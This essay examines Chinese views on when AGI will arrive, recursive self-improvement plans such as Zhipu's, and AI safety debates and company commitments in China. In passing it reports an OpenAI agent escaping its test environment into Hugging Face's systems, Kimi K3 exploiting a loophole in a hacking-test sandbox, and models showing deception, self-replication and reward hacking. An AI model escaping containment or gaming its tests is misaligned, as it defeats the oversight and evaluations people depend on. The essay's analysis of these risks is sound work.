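Chinese respondents have tended to favour rules for AI over a halt to its development. Soon after the pause letter appeared, two research centres that Zeng Yi directs ran an anonymous online poll about it. By 4 April 2023, 566 people had taken part, according to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023). Corvino and Li report that 27% supported pausing systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and another 6% supported a six-month pause on all research into large models. The total, 33%, is close to the 35% of students who favoured a pause a year later. By contrast, 91% of the poll's respondents wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in social services.

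Of the students, 60.7% disagreed that "AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States", and 26% agreed. Corvino and Li read this as a belief that safety depends on cooperation. Most students probably meant that, but a student who thought AI would be unsafe even with cooperation would also have disagreed. There is no good American comparison, since the nearest question Corvino and Li found was about a US-Chinese ban on AI in drone warfare, which 59% of American voters supported.

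The students' answers on regulation and cooperation match the Chinese government's preferences, and some students may have given them out of caution. Their responses were anonymous, but they had to give a WeChat ID to be paid. Corvino and Li acknowledge this problem and say it was hard to control for. Support for regulation was also high in the American polls, so caution is not necessarily the reason for the 85% among the students. The students also named surveillance as their greatest worry about AI, which is a politically awkward answer because the Chinese government relies heavily on surveillance. However, the question did not mention the Chinese state.

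## What Chinese scientists and company heads say about when and how general AI will arrive

The people who run China's leading AI laboratories are mostly missing from surveys, but they give interviews, write open letters and speak at conferences. Few name a year for AGI. They say far more about how to reach it, and that debate has changed a good deal since 2024.

Public statements show how a speaker defines AGI and which views influential people are willing to defend, but not how common those views are, because they leave out scientists whom no journalist asked. Founders who need to raise money have a stake in the date they give. So does the head of a laboratory that depends on grants, who benefits if AGI still needs years of basic research, especially research that uses the laboratory's own method. A retired academic has less to gain but may not have seen the newest systems. A company's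 spending is usually better evidence than a date, because the company loses money if it backs the wrong method.

### From two years to no date at all

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has given one of the shortest and vaguest timelines for AGI. In July 2024 he told the Chinese business outlet 暗涌 that AGI might be two, five or ten years away (2026, 2029 or 2034), but would arrive within our lifetimes. He gave no probabilities for these dates and no test for AGI. A year earlier he had told the same outlet that DeepSeek wanted to explore whether human thought is essentially a process of language. If it is, a language model could become a humanlike general AI. When he gave the 2024 forecast, Liang's own hedge fund was paying for DeepSeek and he had no immediate plans to seek outside investors, so it was probably not a sales pitch.

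The first of the years Liang named is nearly over, and whether AGI arrived in it depends on the definition. *递归自我改进（RSI）成为AI新热词* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 虎嗅网, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has said the company's model GPT-6 Astra reached the threshold of AGI.

Zhang Ya-Qin is a former president of the search company Baidu and the founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research. In talks in 2024, he expected AI to pass a "new Turing test" within five years for information such as text, images and sound, within ten years for acting in the physical world, and within twenty years for biological intelligence, which includes links between brains and computers. His forecast for AGI would therefore be 2029 if AGI means a system for office work, or 2044 if it requires all three abilities. The later date is close to the 2050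 median of the mostly American experts on the LEAP panel.

Tang Jie, a computer science professor at Tsinghua and the founder of Zhipu, names no year for the arrival of AGI. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, makes the GLM models. His fullest recent statement is a letter to staff dated 11 July 2026, reproduced in 36氪's *智谱创始人唐杰发布内部信* (2026). He defines AGI there as the sum of all humanity's intelligence rather than the wisdom of a single genius. Most researchers would call such a system a superintelligence. The only test he accepts is whether a system can create original knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity.

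Later in the letter, Tang departs from this definition. He treats superintelligence as a stage after AGI and borrows an argument from a Google DeepMind report, in which AGI means a model at the level of one human. The argument supposes that the number of such models the world can run grows tenfold each year and reaches 100 million after five years, which implies a starting point of about a thousand. Because the models share one underlying system and can copy experience freely, the group would amount to a superintelligence even if no single model ever surpassed a person. Since the letter uses AGI in two senses, any date Tang had given for it would have been hard to interpret.

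Tang is bolder about the near term. In June 2026 a social media user asked when a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Fable. Elon Musk guessed the first quarter of 2027, and Tang replied that it would not take that long, 华尔街见闻 reported. Kimi K3.1 Pro's high score in October suggests that Tang was right.

Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads model development at Tencent, also avoids giving a date. At a company event in June 2026, he called AI a "long-term game" whose second half was just starting, and compared its current state to personal computers in the 1970s (Deng, 2026, *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’*). His remarks were more about products and markets than about machine intelligence, and he did not define AGI. He was also responding to the complaint that Tencent had fallen behind, and a company in that position has reason to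 describe the race as long.

Other well-known scientists have focused on how general AI could be reached. Huang Tiejun, the founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, describes three routes: "information models" built from big data and computing power, "embodied models" that learn by acting, and emulation of the brain. Song-Chun Zhu, who directs the separate Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), holds that the first cannot lead to general AI. Neither Huang nor Zhu gives a year for any route in the statements included in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025). This is understandable in Zhu's case, because he cannot use progress on a route he rejects to predict when general AI will arrive.

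### The argument that language models are not enough

A large language model is a network with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In basic training, it learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in enormous amounts of text. The argument for building bigger models is based on the scaling law, the observation that performance improves fairly predictably as developers add data, computing power and parameters.

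In their 2025 study, Hannas and colleagues asked how many of China's leading scientists doubt that language models will lead to general AI, and what those scientists propose to do about it. They gathered public statements by senior scientists, then searched a research database, in Chinese and English, for papers since 2021 by mainly Chinese authors that mentioned both general AI and language models. The database search found about 35 papers, and web searches added 43 more. The lead analyst discarded 15 of the 78 as off topic. A specialist read the remaining 63 and chose 24 as examples of work on problems that keep language models from becoming general.

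This kind of search can show that doubters exist but not how common they are. The team did not look equally hard for Chinese scientists who think language models will suffice, and having a specialist pick out papers about flaws tilted the results towards criticism. Zhu is an author of six of the 24 papers. Several others are about improving language models, for instance by reducing the resources needed to adapt them to new uses, which an enthusiast would also want to do. Tang co-wrote one of the papers, from 2021, with a group that included Yang Zhilin, who later founded Moonshot, the company behind Kimi. Hannas and colleagues have good enough evidence for their conclusion that an influential part of China's AI community shares Western critics' misgivings. Their further suggestion, that this variety may give China an advantage in the race to general AI, is much more speculative.

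The doubters also disagree about how serious the problem is. Most of those quoted wanted to add something to language models. Tang said scaling could still go much further but did not guarantee general AI, and that human-level AI would have to be "embodied in the world". Zhang named inefficient computation and a failure to truly understand the physical world among the main weaknesses, and wanted to combine language models with explicit knowledge of how the world works. Huang expected the scaling laws to keep holding, but thought models also needed to process input from several senses in real time.

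Zhu goes further and compares the achievements of China's language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. He argues, roughly, that a language model given a huge amount of data and the one small task of predicting text learns which words tend to go together, but not what causes what. In his view, a general intelligence must handle tasks that nobody defined in advance, so it must be able to set tasks for itself. To do that it needs something to care about, which a next-word predictor lacks. Adding parameters, he argues, makes the predictor better at its one task without supplying what is missing.

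The claim that prediction teaches only surface patterns is the doubtful step in Zhu's argument. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks whom Hannas and colleagues cite for the opposing view, argues that language models already reason when they predict the next symbol, and that prediction is a plausible account of how the brain learns. On this view, a model must learn some physics to predict physics textbooks well enough. If Hinton is right, scaling can provide at least part of what Zhu says it cannot.

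Zhu and the other critics propose three main alternatives, which overlap:

- **Embodied AI** learns by acting in a real or simulated environment and seeing what happens. Huang contrasts this with language models, whose abilities emerge from a fixed body of data.
- **Brain-inspired AI** takes several forms. Zeng Yi, whose 2021 survey asked Chinese scholars about strong AI, works with spiking neural networks, in which artificial nerve cells exchange brief pulses and the timing of the pulses carries information. Xu Bo and Mu-ming Poo, two institute directors at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, would replace or improve the standard training method, which works backwards from each error to adjust the network's connections, with learning rules closer to those of living brains.
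- **Value-driven AI**, Zhu's own programme, builds in values that lead the system to choose its own tasks. BIGAI's test of general AI covers vision, language, cognition, movement and learning, and then checks five levels of values, from elementary concern for oneself to the values of a group.

Zhu's definition of general AI is stricter than most because it requires a system to set its own tasks. A system that did every office task on request but never set its own would meet many American definitions but not his.

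### How the objections look in late 2026

In January 2025, when OpenAI's o1 was new, Hannas and colleagues wrote that there was no theoretical basis for believing that reasoning would emerge from ever better next-word prediction. Zhu listed a lack of mathematical reasoning among the reasons why language models could not lead to general AI. This objection has held up worst, because AI systems built on language models have since solved famous open problems in mathematics.

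Zhu specifically said that enlarging existing models could not achieve general AI. Nobody has shown that to be wrong, because developers also trained models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and let them use tools and work for long periods. Tang has said that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, more or less ended the exploration of chat as a way of building models, and that Zhipu then bet on coding and reasoning. The critics who wanted to add something to language models have a fair claim to have been right, and a much stronger one than those who called the whole approach a dead end.

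Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, also objected in the 2025 study that language models don't know when or why they are wrong. A Zhipu project from September 2026 is a partial counterexample. An AI agent using the company's GLM-5.3 model spent two weeks tuning the software that runs a sister model on Chinese-made chips. Among other things, it found the source of a delay in moving data through two programming languages, and repairs by engineers or the agent itself cut the overhead of those transfers from over 30% to under 1%, according to 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026). But Tang also reported that agents usually got stuck because they did not know why performance had dropped, and rarely because they couldn't write the code. His team had to build tools that gave quick, local and checkable feedback on each change. The weakness Zheng described remains, although engineers can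 now work around it where such checks exist.

Continual learning is less settled. Tang's letter says that memory, continual learning and self-judgement, three problems that people once thought would require a new paradigm, are gradually disappearing. He argues that long inputs and document retrieval are approaching a kind of memory, and that releasing new models more often approaches continual learning. The second claim is weak, because replacing a model every few months does not produce one that learns while in use. 虎嗅网 still lists catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills when a network learns new ones, among the obstacles to full self-improvement.

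Doubts about AI's abilities in the physical world have been tested least, since most progress has been in software and mathematics, where a computer can check the result. Zhu's complaint that language models are inherently uninterpretable also stands. Tang implicitly accepts it, since his letter promises resources on the order of ten billion, presumably yuan, for research into how models reach their decisions.

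Tang's own view has changed. Before 2025 he told audiences that human-level AI needed a body of some kind and that the workings of the brain might inspire it. In July 2026 he named three goals on the way to AGI, without mentioning bodies or brains among them: very long tasks, fully autonomous systems of agents, and self-evolution. Researchers at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, have extended the idea of scaling beyond text. Chen (2026), in *China’s ByteDance discovers new scaling law that could sustain AI boom*, reported that they had studied how fast AI agents improve by performing real-world tasks. Huang also wanted embodied models to learn from what happens after an action, though in ByteDance's work software takes most of the actions.

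### Zhipu's plan for models that train themselves

In 2026 several Chinese laboratories began to talk openly about recursive self-improvement. Yao raised it early, at the AGI-Next summit in Beijing in January, and was relaxed about it. He argued that AI was already learning from itself, pointing out that Anthropic's Claude had written about 95% of the code of its own programming tool, Claude Code, and he expected the change to be gradual. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that in March Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, told a state-backed technology forum that "self-evolution" would be AI's biggest trend over the next year and that her team could already see a practical path to it. Her forecast gives a timeframe for what researchers will work on, but not for when they will succeed.

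Zhipu has made the largest public commitment to AGI. In his July letter, Tang announced a two-year plan called "Touch High" (摸高), which puts AGI research ahead of short-term income. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) lists the plan's four priorities as long tasks, autonomous agents, fully self-trained models and "extreme safety governance".

Tang argues for self-training because he expects high-quality human data to run out soon. Zhipu intends to make its own data by having AI systems compete with and test one another. It also plans to let a system rewrite its own code inside a closed-off test environment, so that it can improve without waiting for human engineers. Tang admits that this may use more computing power but thinks it saves people's time, which is scarcer. Foreign companies are planning clusters of one or two million chips, which he suspects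 are meant for models that train themselves.

Two months later the plan had money behind it. Zhipu raised 33.5 billion yuan in September and earmarked 60% of it, about 20 billion, for recursive self-improvement, 凤凰网 reported. The company said that each new GLM model would train in environments built by the one before. In this design the older model does three jobs:

1. It generates training data and filters it, with automatic checks and some human sampling.
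2. It turns real-world work into practice tasks, attempts them itself, and writes the programs that check the answers.
3. It helps to optimise the software that trains and runs the models.

The September tuning project is an example of the third job. *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现* (吕, 2026) reports that the agent did most of the work and that throughput, the amount the system processes in a given time, rose 3.2 times. People still set the goals, built the feedback tools and reviewed every risky change. Tang said that Zhipu was still far from recursive self-improvement, "but the smallest loop already exists".

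Calling this a loop overstates it, because the agent reduced the computing power needed to run a model but didn't make the model more intelligent. The software for these chips was also immature, with missing components and documentation so poor that engineers often had to guess. Much of the gain may therefore be a one-time improvement that any good engineering team would get from a new system. The process would become a loop only if the saved computing power or the record of the agent's work helped produce a better successor. Tang expects the record to help, since each task an agent completes can become a training exercise for the next model.

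Tang's investors have an obvious interest in hearing this. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and by July its market value had risen about tenfold. The letter appeared three days after the first group of shareholders became free to sell. But 20 billion yuan is a lot to spend on something the company doesn't believe in, so the plan is fairly strong evidence that Zhipu's leaders expect automated research to pay off, though weaker evidence about when. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li 2026) reported that by November Tang was calling self-improvement a critical path to AGI, while warning of new risks to human oversight.

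### Five levels of self-improvement

Interest in AI that builds its own successors extends beyond Zhipu. On 10 September 2026, thirty-five Chinese researchers, including some from ByteDance, Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, published *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a roadmap for such systems. One of their reasons is the rising cost of developing advanced models, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* The roadmap sorts systems by which decisions people have handed over to them, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026).

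| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out improvements that people designed |
| 2 | Finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them |
| 3 | Also decides what to learn next |
| 4 | Also decides how to adapt after its release |
| 5 | Can redesign the process of improvement itself |

The researchers placed 491 existing papers on this scale. Of these, 75.4% fell into Levels 1 and 2, and 29 papers (5.9%) reached Level 5. Level 5 does not require unlimited self-improvement or independence from people. A small program that rewrites its own improvement routine could qualify and gain almost nothing from it, and people can still set objectives, protect the tests and veto a release. Zhu's ideal of a machine that sets its own tasks goes beyond what this roadmap requires.

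To the researchers, coding looks like the clearest route to self-improvement, because tests can quickly show whether a change to a program works. Feedback in robotics, science and medicine is slower and more expensive. If they are right, AI could improve itself greatly in software while the physical abilities in Zhang's second stage lag behind.

The label "recursive self-improvement" has become fashionable. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), a review of the evidence behind such claims, lists works that apply it to city navigation, financial trading and product recommendations. Zhao Zhimin sets a more demanding test in 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a review of the field for a Chinese audience. Zhao asks whether an improved system is also better at making the next improvement, and calls the point at which this happens "ignition".

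Suppose a system's first round of self-improvement makes it 20% better. If each later gain is half the last, the system will never be more than about 46% better than it was at the start. If every round brings another 20%, it will be about six times as good after ten rounds. If the gains grow, the result is an intelligence explosion. These cases look the same after one round, and Zhipu has shown roughly one round.

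Zhao found no public evidence of ignition as of September 2026. The best case he discusses is AIDE², a research system that ran unsupervised for eight days and produced seven successive improved versions of itself. The gains carried over to tasks it had not seen, but nobody showed that the later versions were better than the earlier ones at improving a system. A study led by Tsinghua researchers suggests where the difficulty may lie. According to Turing Post, the study separates two skills in agents that train other models: carrying out a training plan, including preparing data and fixing bugs, and changing the plan when another method would work better. Zhao reports a similar limit on the AI4AI-Bench benchmark, where most agents did not change the core learning algorithm.

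In November, after Zhao's review, METR estimated that AI was responsible for most of Anthropic's recent speedup. This is the strongest evidence so far that AI can accelerate its own development. There appears to be no comparable public estimate for a Chinese company.

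## What Chinese scientists and companies say about the dangers

Chinese scientists disagree about the dangers of AI as much as they do about how to build it. Some fear that humans will lose control of AI or even go extinct. Others worry more about fraud, cyberattacks and unemployment, or dismiss talk of superintelligence as hype.

Experts in China generally avoid contradicting the Communist Party in public, so their statements need careful reading. But according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a 2026 essay on the blog Logogram, they can speak quite freely on subjects where the leadership has no settled view, and what they choose to say on those subjects gives some indication of what they think. Their warnings about AI are also unlikely to be staged for foreigners, since most of those the essay covers were in Chinese, and many were speeches to Chinese audiences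 that nobody promoted abroad.

### Zeng Yi's case for slowing down

Zeng Yi, who ran the 2021 survey on strong AI, made his case for slowing the development of superintelligence in a dialogue with the commentator Peng Fei. People's Daily, the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee, published it on 9 January 2026. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) later printed excerpts in English, in which the argument has four steps:

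1. AGI would still be a tool for processing information, but superintelligence would be more like a living thing. It would surpass people in every respect, become conscious and think in ways people could not follow, so it would be harder to control.
2. Nobody knows whether it would be "super-altruistic" or "super-malevolent". Even a small mismatch between its goals and human values could be catastrophic, because its abilities would magnify the error.
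3. Current methods can deal with privacy leaks and disinformation, but would probably fail on superintelligence. The main one is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. People would struggle to rate reasoning they could not follow.
4. The damage could be irreversible, so it is better to slow down and lay a solid foundation for safety first.

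The first step of Zeng's argument is the weakest, because anyone who thinks machines can't be conscious can reject it. In September 2026 Gu Yekai wrote in People's Daily that AI has no consciousness, and that whether it does good or harm depends on who uses it, how, and for what purpose. But Zeng's argument does not need consciousness, because the second and third steps apply to any very capable system with slightly wrong goals. In July an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which was a problem whether or not the agent was conscious. Gu also compared AI without reins to a wild horse that escapes human control, so he and Zeng disagree less about the danger than about its cause.

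Zeng's long-term remedy is harder to defend. He wants superintelligence to develop its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism instead of only following rules that people impose. But a system that forms its own morality may form one that people reject, and no reliable test can tell real altruism from a good imitation. Letting a machine work out its own values also means giving up some control over it, which is hard to reconcile with his speech at the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 4 July 2026. He said there that people must never forget their responsibility to control AI, and that the risk of AI replacing humanity and causing its extinction has always existed, according to Guancha's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026).

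### What it means that a Party newspaper printed it

The dialogue shows that in January 2026 a scientist could argue for slowing superintelligence in the Party's most important newspaper. Because the scientist was talking with one of the paper's own commentators, the argument carried more weight than it would have in an ordinary guest article. But the dialogue was not an editorial, and China Daily noted that the views were not necessarily its own.

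Zeng also made the argument easy to publish by praising China's proposals for global AI governance and saying that countries with advanced AI had a greater duty to prevent reckless development. A slowdown would have hurt American companies the most, because they were in the lead.

The reaction was different when Dario Amodei, the head of the American company Anthropic, called for a coordinated slowdown in September. China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026). The printing of Zeng's dialogue is therefore good evidence that Chinese officials tolerate worry about superintelligence, but poor evidence that they would accept a slowdown. The subject still remained open for discussion. On 1 October a Chinese state newspaper ran Science and Technology Daily's *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗*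 (2026), whose title means "With frequent loss-of-control incidents, does AI development need to slow down?" The article opens with incidents at OpenAI.

### Other scientists who fear losing control

Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. The Economist reported in August 2024 that he considered AI a greater threat to people than nuclear or biological weapons. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2024 he signed an international statement urging governments to set up institutions for AI "emergency preparedness". This demand is more modest than Zeng's, because it lets development continue.

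Zhang Ya-Qin, the former Baidu president, expects the risks to grow with each of the three stages in his forecast. He has proposed spending about a tenth of AI investment on research into the risks, which would be a large increase for most companies. The money would help only if researchers knew what to work on, and Zeng thinks the main current method will fail.

Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has written about the dangers of AI for longer than most. In a 2015 article he hoped that a machine "superbrain" would be less narrow-minded than people, but admitted it was unclear "whether we'll encounter angels or devils". In 2021 he and six colleagues published a paper that named three sources of danger from AGI: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and a machine consciousness that nobody can control. The Logogram essay describes the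 paper's remedies as muddled. For example, the paper first recommends evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AGI human values, then calls this extremely difficult and says the only way is to copy a whole human brain.

Huang's views on slowing AI development have also shifted. In 2023 he signed the open letter that called for a six-month pause, but in 2025 he said it was better to build stronger shields than to blunt the spear. This can work only if defence keeps up with attack. Huang has called for as much investment in dealing with the risks as in development, but he doubted that anyone would provide it. His own academy has not produced much safety research.

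Zhou Zhihua, a machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, took the most restrictive position. In a 2018 essay for the magazine of the China Computer Federation, he argued that serious researchers should not work on strong AI even if it is possible. He reasoned that a machine with human intelligence, a machine's speed and a will of its own would have no reason to remain a tool. He noted that mainstream research at the time wasn't trying to build such a machine, but companies such as Zhipu now name AGI as their goal. His rule also needs a clear line between useful tools and strong AI, and developers have made their tools steadily more general without encountering one.

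Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants AI safety and ability to advance at the same pace. He calls this the "AI-45° Law", after the angle of the line on a graph of safety against ability. Nobody has the common scale needed to draw that graph, but the law is easier to apply as a rule for spending. His state-backed laboratory does some of China's best work on testing for dangerous abilities.

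### Misuse, jobs and social order

Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China, has long regarded loss of control as a present problem. In 2022 he said that people had expected to lose control of machines only when machines became about as intelligent as humans, but had already lost it while machine intelligence was still rudimentary. He meant that neural networks behave in ways their makers can't reliably predict or explain. He recommended laws and public pressure to deal with deliberate misuse, such as fraud with faked video, and testing and supervision throughout a system's life to deal with accidents. He advises RealAI, a company that sells AI security, so he benefits when customers worry about these problems.

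Zhang Bo dismissed the danger of people using AI to make weapons, which now looks like a mistake. In 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory tested about 20 Chinese and Western models and found that they already posed some real risk of helping people to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, according to Import AI, an American newsletter. It also found early signs of more worrying abilities, including deception and self-replication. Zhang has since warned that people will lose control of superintelligent machines.

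The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated think tank, argues for putting misuse first. Its November 2025 report accepts that people could lose control of AGI, but ranks this as a medium-to-low priority because it is unlikely to happen soon, according to *AI Safety in China #24* by Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. CAICT also tested coding models and found that most had too few safeguards against use in cyberattacks, a current weakness that companies can fix.

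But risk depends on severity as well as likelihood, and safeguards against loss of control may take years to develop. Ranking dangers by what is likely soon can therefore delay that work until it is too late. There is some evidence that this is happening. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that protection against misuse was improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

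"Safety" also has a wider meaning in China than in most English-language debates. The Chinese word 安全 covers both safety and security, and Chinese rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that important parts of the state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". A company that says it takes 安全 seriously may therefore mean that its model avoids forbidden political subjects.

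The scientists warn less about jobs, although many respondents to Zeng's 2021 survey mentioned unemployment. Huang comes closest: he expects machines that can do anything people can, only much faster, and asks what will be left for people to do. He also distinguishes sudden dangers, such as the first atomic bomb, from slow ones, such as pollution from fertiliser. He counts the flood of poor AI-written text among the slow dangers, which are easy to neglect because no single event alarms people.

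### Whether extinction is a distraction

Song-Chun Zhu, the critic of language models who heads BIGAI, said in a January 2025 speech that the race to general AI was even more a struggle to control the narrative than a technological competition. CSET published the speech in English as *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Anyone who agrees with Zhu can discount American warnings both because they concern a technology that he thinks cannot become general AI and because they may promote an American story about who leads. The foreign ministry's "fearmongering" charge rests on a similar suspicion that calls to slow down are meant to hold China back.

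Knowing who gains from a warning does not settle whether it is true, though the question is reasonable. Some warnings also go against the interests of those who give them. Anthropic told prospective investors about existential dangers in its stock-market prospectus, and one of its researchers resigned to warn that AI companies sincerely believe their technology could kill everyone within a decade. Huang and Zhou Zhihua raised the fear in Chinese in 2015 and 2018, long before China had a language model to hold back, so it did not begin as a plan to contain Chinese companies.

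Some Chinese scholars dismiss superintelligence as a media fad or a form of entertainment. Yang Qingfeng, a scholar of technology ethics at Fudan University, responds to them in *Superintelligence and the Resolution of Ontological Dilemmas* (2026). Yang agrees that industry and the media drive much of the talk, but argues that fixating on the hype distracts from the question of what kind of thing a superintelligence would be.

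### What company heads said in 2026

Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the "type of risk" that American companies were debating. He said developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could "also feel the risks". Reuters reported the remarks, and Thorbecke (2026) quoted them in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* Xu also said that a balance was necessary.

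He may be right that experience explains some of the difference in alarm between the two countries. But Huawei sells AI chips and would profit from a faster race. Chinese models have also begun to misbehave in tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, exploited a loophole in the closed environment where an American company, Frontier Security, was testing its hacking skills. Waiting to feel the risks is especially dangerous for companies that release open-weight models, because anyone can download the trained parameters and the company cannot recall them.

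Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, and his co-authors warned in a recent company paper that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy". This is a narrower concern than Zeng's. In October Concordia described how DeepSeek tries to prevent "reward hacking", in which an agent earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. If Liang and his co-authors meant reward hacking, they were describing an engineering problem in systems that DeepSeek already runs. Their warning is credible because it does not help DeepSeek sell those systems, but it does not show that Liang fears human extinction.

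Tang Jie of Zhipu has warned more strongly about AI self-improvement, but he is also spending heavily on it. Like many American company heads, he treats the danger as a reason to be careful but not to stop.

### What companies promised and what they published

In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed AI Safety Commitments organised by a state-backed industry alliance. The companies promised to assess models before release, to keep testing them afterwards, including with simulated attacks, and to fix any weaknesses. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues report that an updated version in July 2025 added a promise to assess the abuse of AI in "frontier fields", and that five more companies signed. The update came from the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls China's self-described counterpart to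 the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries.

DeepSeek did not join the second round, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* In an earlier international pledge, made in Seoul in 2024, companies agreed to publish their limits for severe risks. The same article reports that none of the Chinese signatories had done so as of 2025, although compliance was also uneven among signatories from other countries.

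The most detailed Chinese plan is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia released in July 2025. It covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, among other dangers, and works in roughly this order:

1. Before training a model, developers predict its abilities from the scaling laws.
2. Before release, they test it for dangerous abilities. For biology, they use sets of questions that show how much the model knows about laboratory work and hazardous agents.
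3. If the model approaches a "yellow line", an early warning, they add protection and oversight before continuing.
4. If it crosses a "red line", such as making harmful biological agents easier to obtain, they may have to restrict its development or release.
5. After release, they keep monitoring it.

The framework is a model for other developers, so it binds no company. Leading US laboratories have written their own policies of this kind, and California has required large developers to publish and follow them since January 2026. China requires security assessments before release, but Zhang, Kodama and colleagues found that its rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. They recommend that regulators also require tests for catastrophic risks.

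Chinese companies publish few safety test results. China Economic Review (2026), in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, describes a review by the American research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis found safety results for 31 of them (3.6%). Only nine had results at or before launch, and 813 had no safety disclosure. The 3.6% figure probably exaggerates the problem, since a count that goes back to 2021 must include many weak models that needed little testing. Companies may also test in private, as DeepSeek reportedly has for self-replication and hacking abilities. But outsiders cannot check private tests, and leading US laboratories usually publish a safety report with each major model.

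There are signs that Chinese companies are taking safety more seriously. Concordia's newsletter reported in autumn 2026 that Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 in stages, Moonshot had curbed Kimi's use for cyberattacks, and ByteDance had set up a safety department. In December, Thorbecke (2026) judged in *The AI arms race has a new front* that it was becoming harder for the Chinese industry to treat safety as a minor concern. But the models are becoming more dangerous. Concordia reported in August that its risk indices had risen several-fold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

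American researchers have resigned in protest and publicly criticised their employers, which gives outsiders some idea of what happens inside. Nobody at a leading Chinese company appears to have done the same, so outsiders know less about those companies. Chinese staff may be less worried, or they may have more to lose by speaking.

### Safety research is growing from a small base

Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI over the previous six months and named 11 key research groups. The July 2026 edition counted 57 such papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, and 28 key groups, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

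The monthly number has therefore almost quadrupled in about two years. Single months can be unusual, but this rise is too large to be explained by one good month alone. The counts don't measure quality or how fast the rest of Chinese AI research grew.

Most of this work takes place outside the companies that build the leading models. Twenty of the 28 groups are at universities, and Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote about one paper in ten. Nick Corvino, who also surveyed students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, wrote in October 2026 that independent safety researchers have "basically no money". Chinese donors give them little, and foreign charities can fund work in China only through a registered office or a Chinese partner. Safety researchers in China therefore usually depend on universities, state-backed laboratories or paying customers, any of which can discourage awkward findings.

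### Whose voices reach foreign readers

Foreign readers mostly hear from Chinese experts who attend international meetings or speak to foreign journalists. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* that a Concordia delegation briefed staff at OpenAI's headquarters in October 2026. Zhou Bowen and the policy scholar Xue Lan spoke at Concordia's Shanghai forum in July alongside the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Experts who choose to take part in such meetings are probably more worried about AI, and keener on cooperation, than their colleagues.

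Chinese company leaders seem to discuss subjects other than AI's dangers when they talk among themselves. Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent sent leading figures to the AGI-Next summit in January 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), the main topics were competition with the United States, open and closed models, business and the future of the technology, and safety was not among them. Observers abroad can also easily miss what Chinese philosophers and lawyers say. In July 2026 Yang and colleagues at Fudan published *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, a report in Chinese on the risks of superintelligence and the ethical response to them. Its expert advisers came from universities, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and a state standards institute.

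The surveys suggest that the best-known figures have fairly typical fears but less typical views on what to do about them. Most respondents to Zeng's 2021 survey saw an existential risk in strong AI, but most also wanted it developed, and only about a third of respondents in two later polls supported a pause. So Zeng's call to slow down is probably a minority view among educated Chinese people. His survey could overstate how common the fear is, because people who answer a questionnaire from a prominent critic of AI may be more worried than average.

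## Chinese official documents and leaders' speeches

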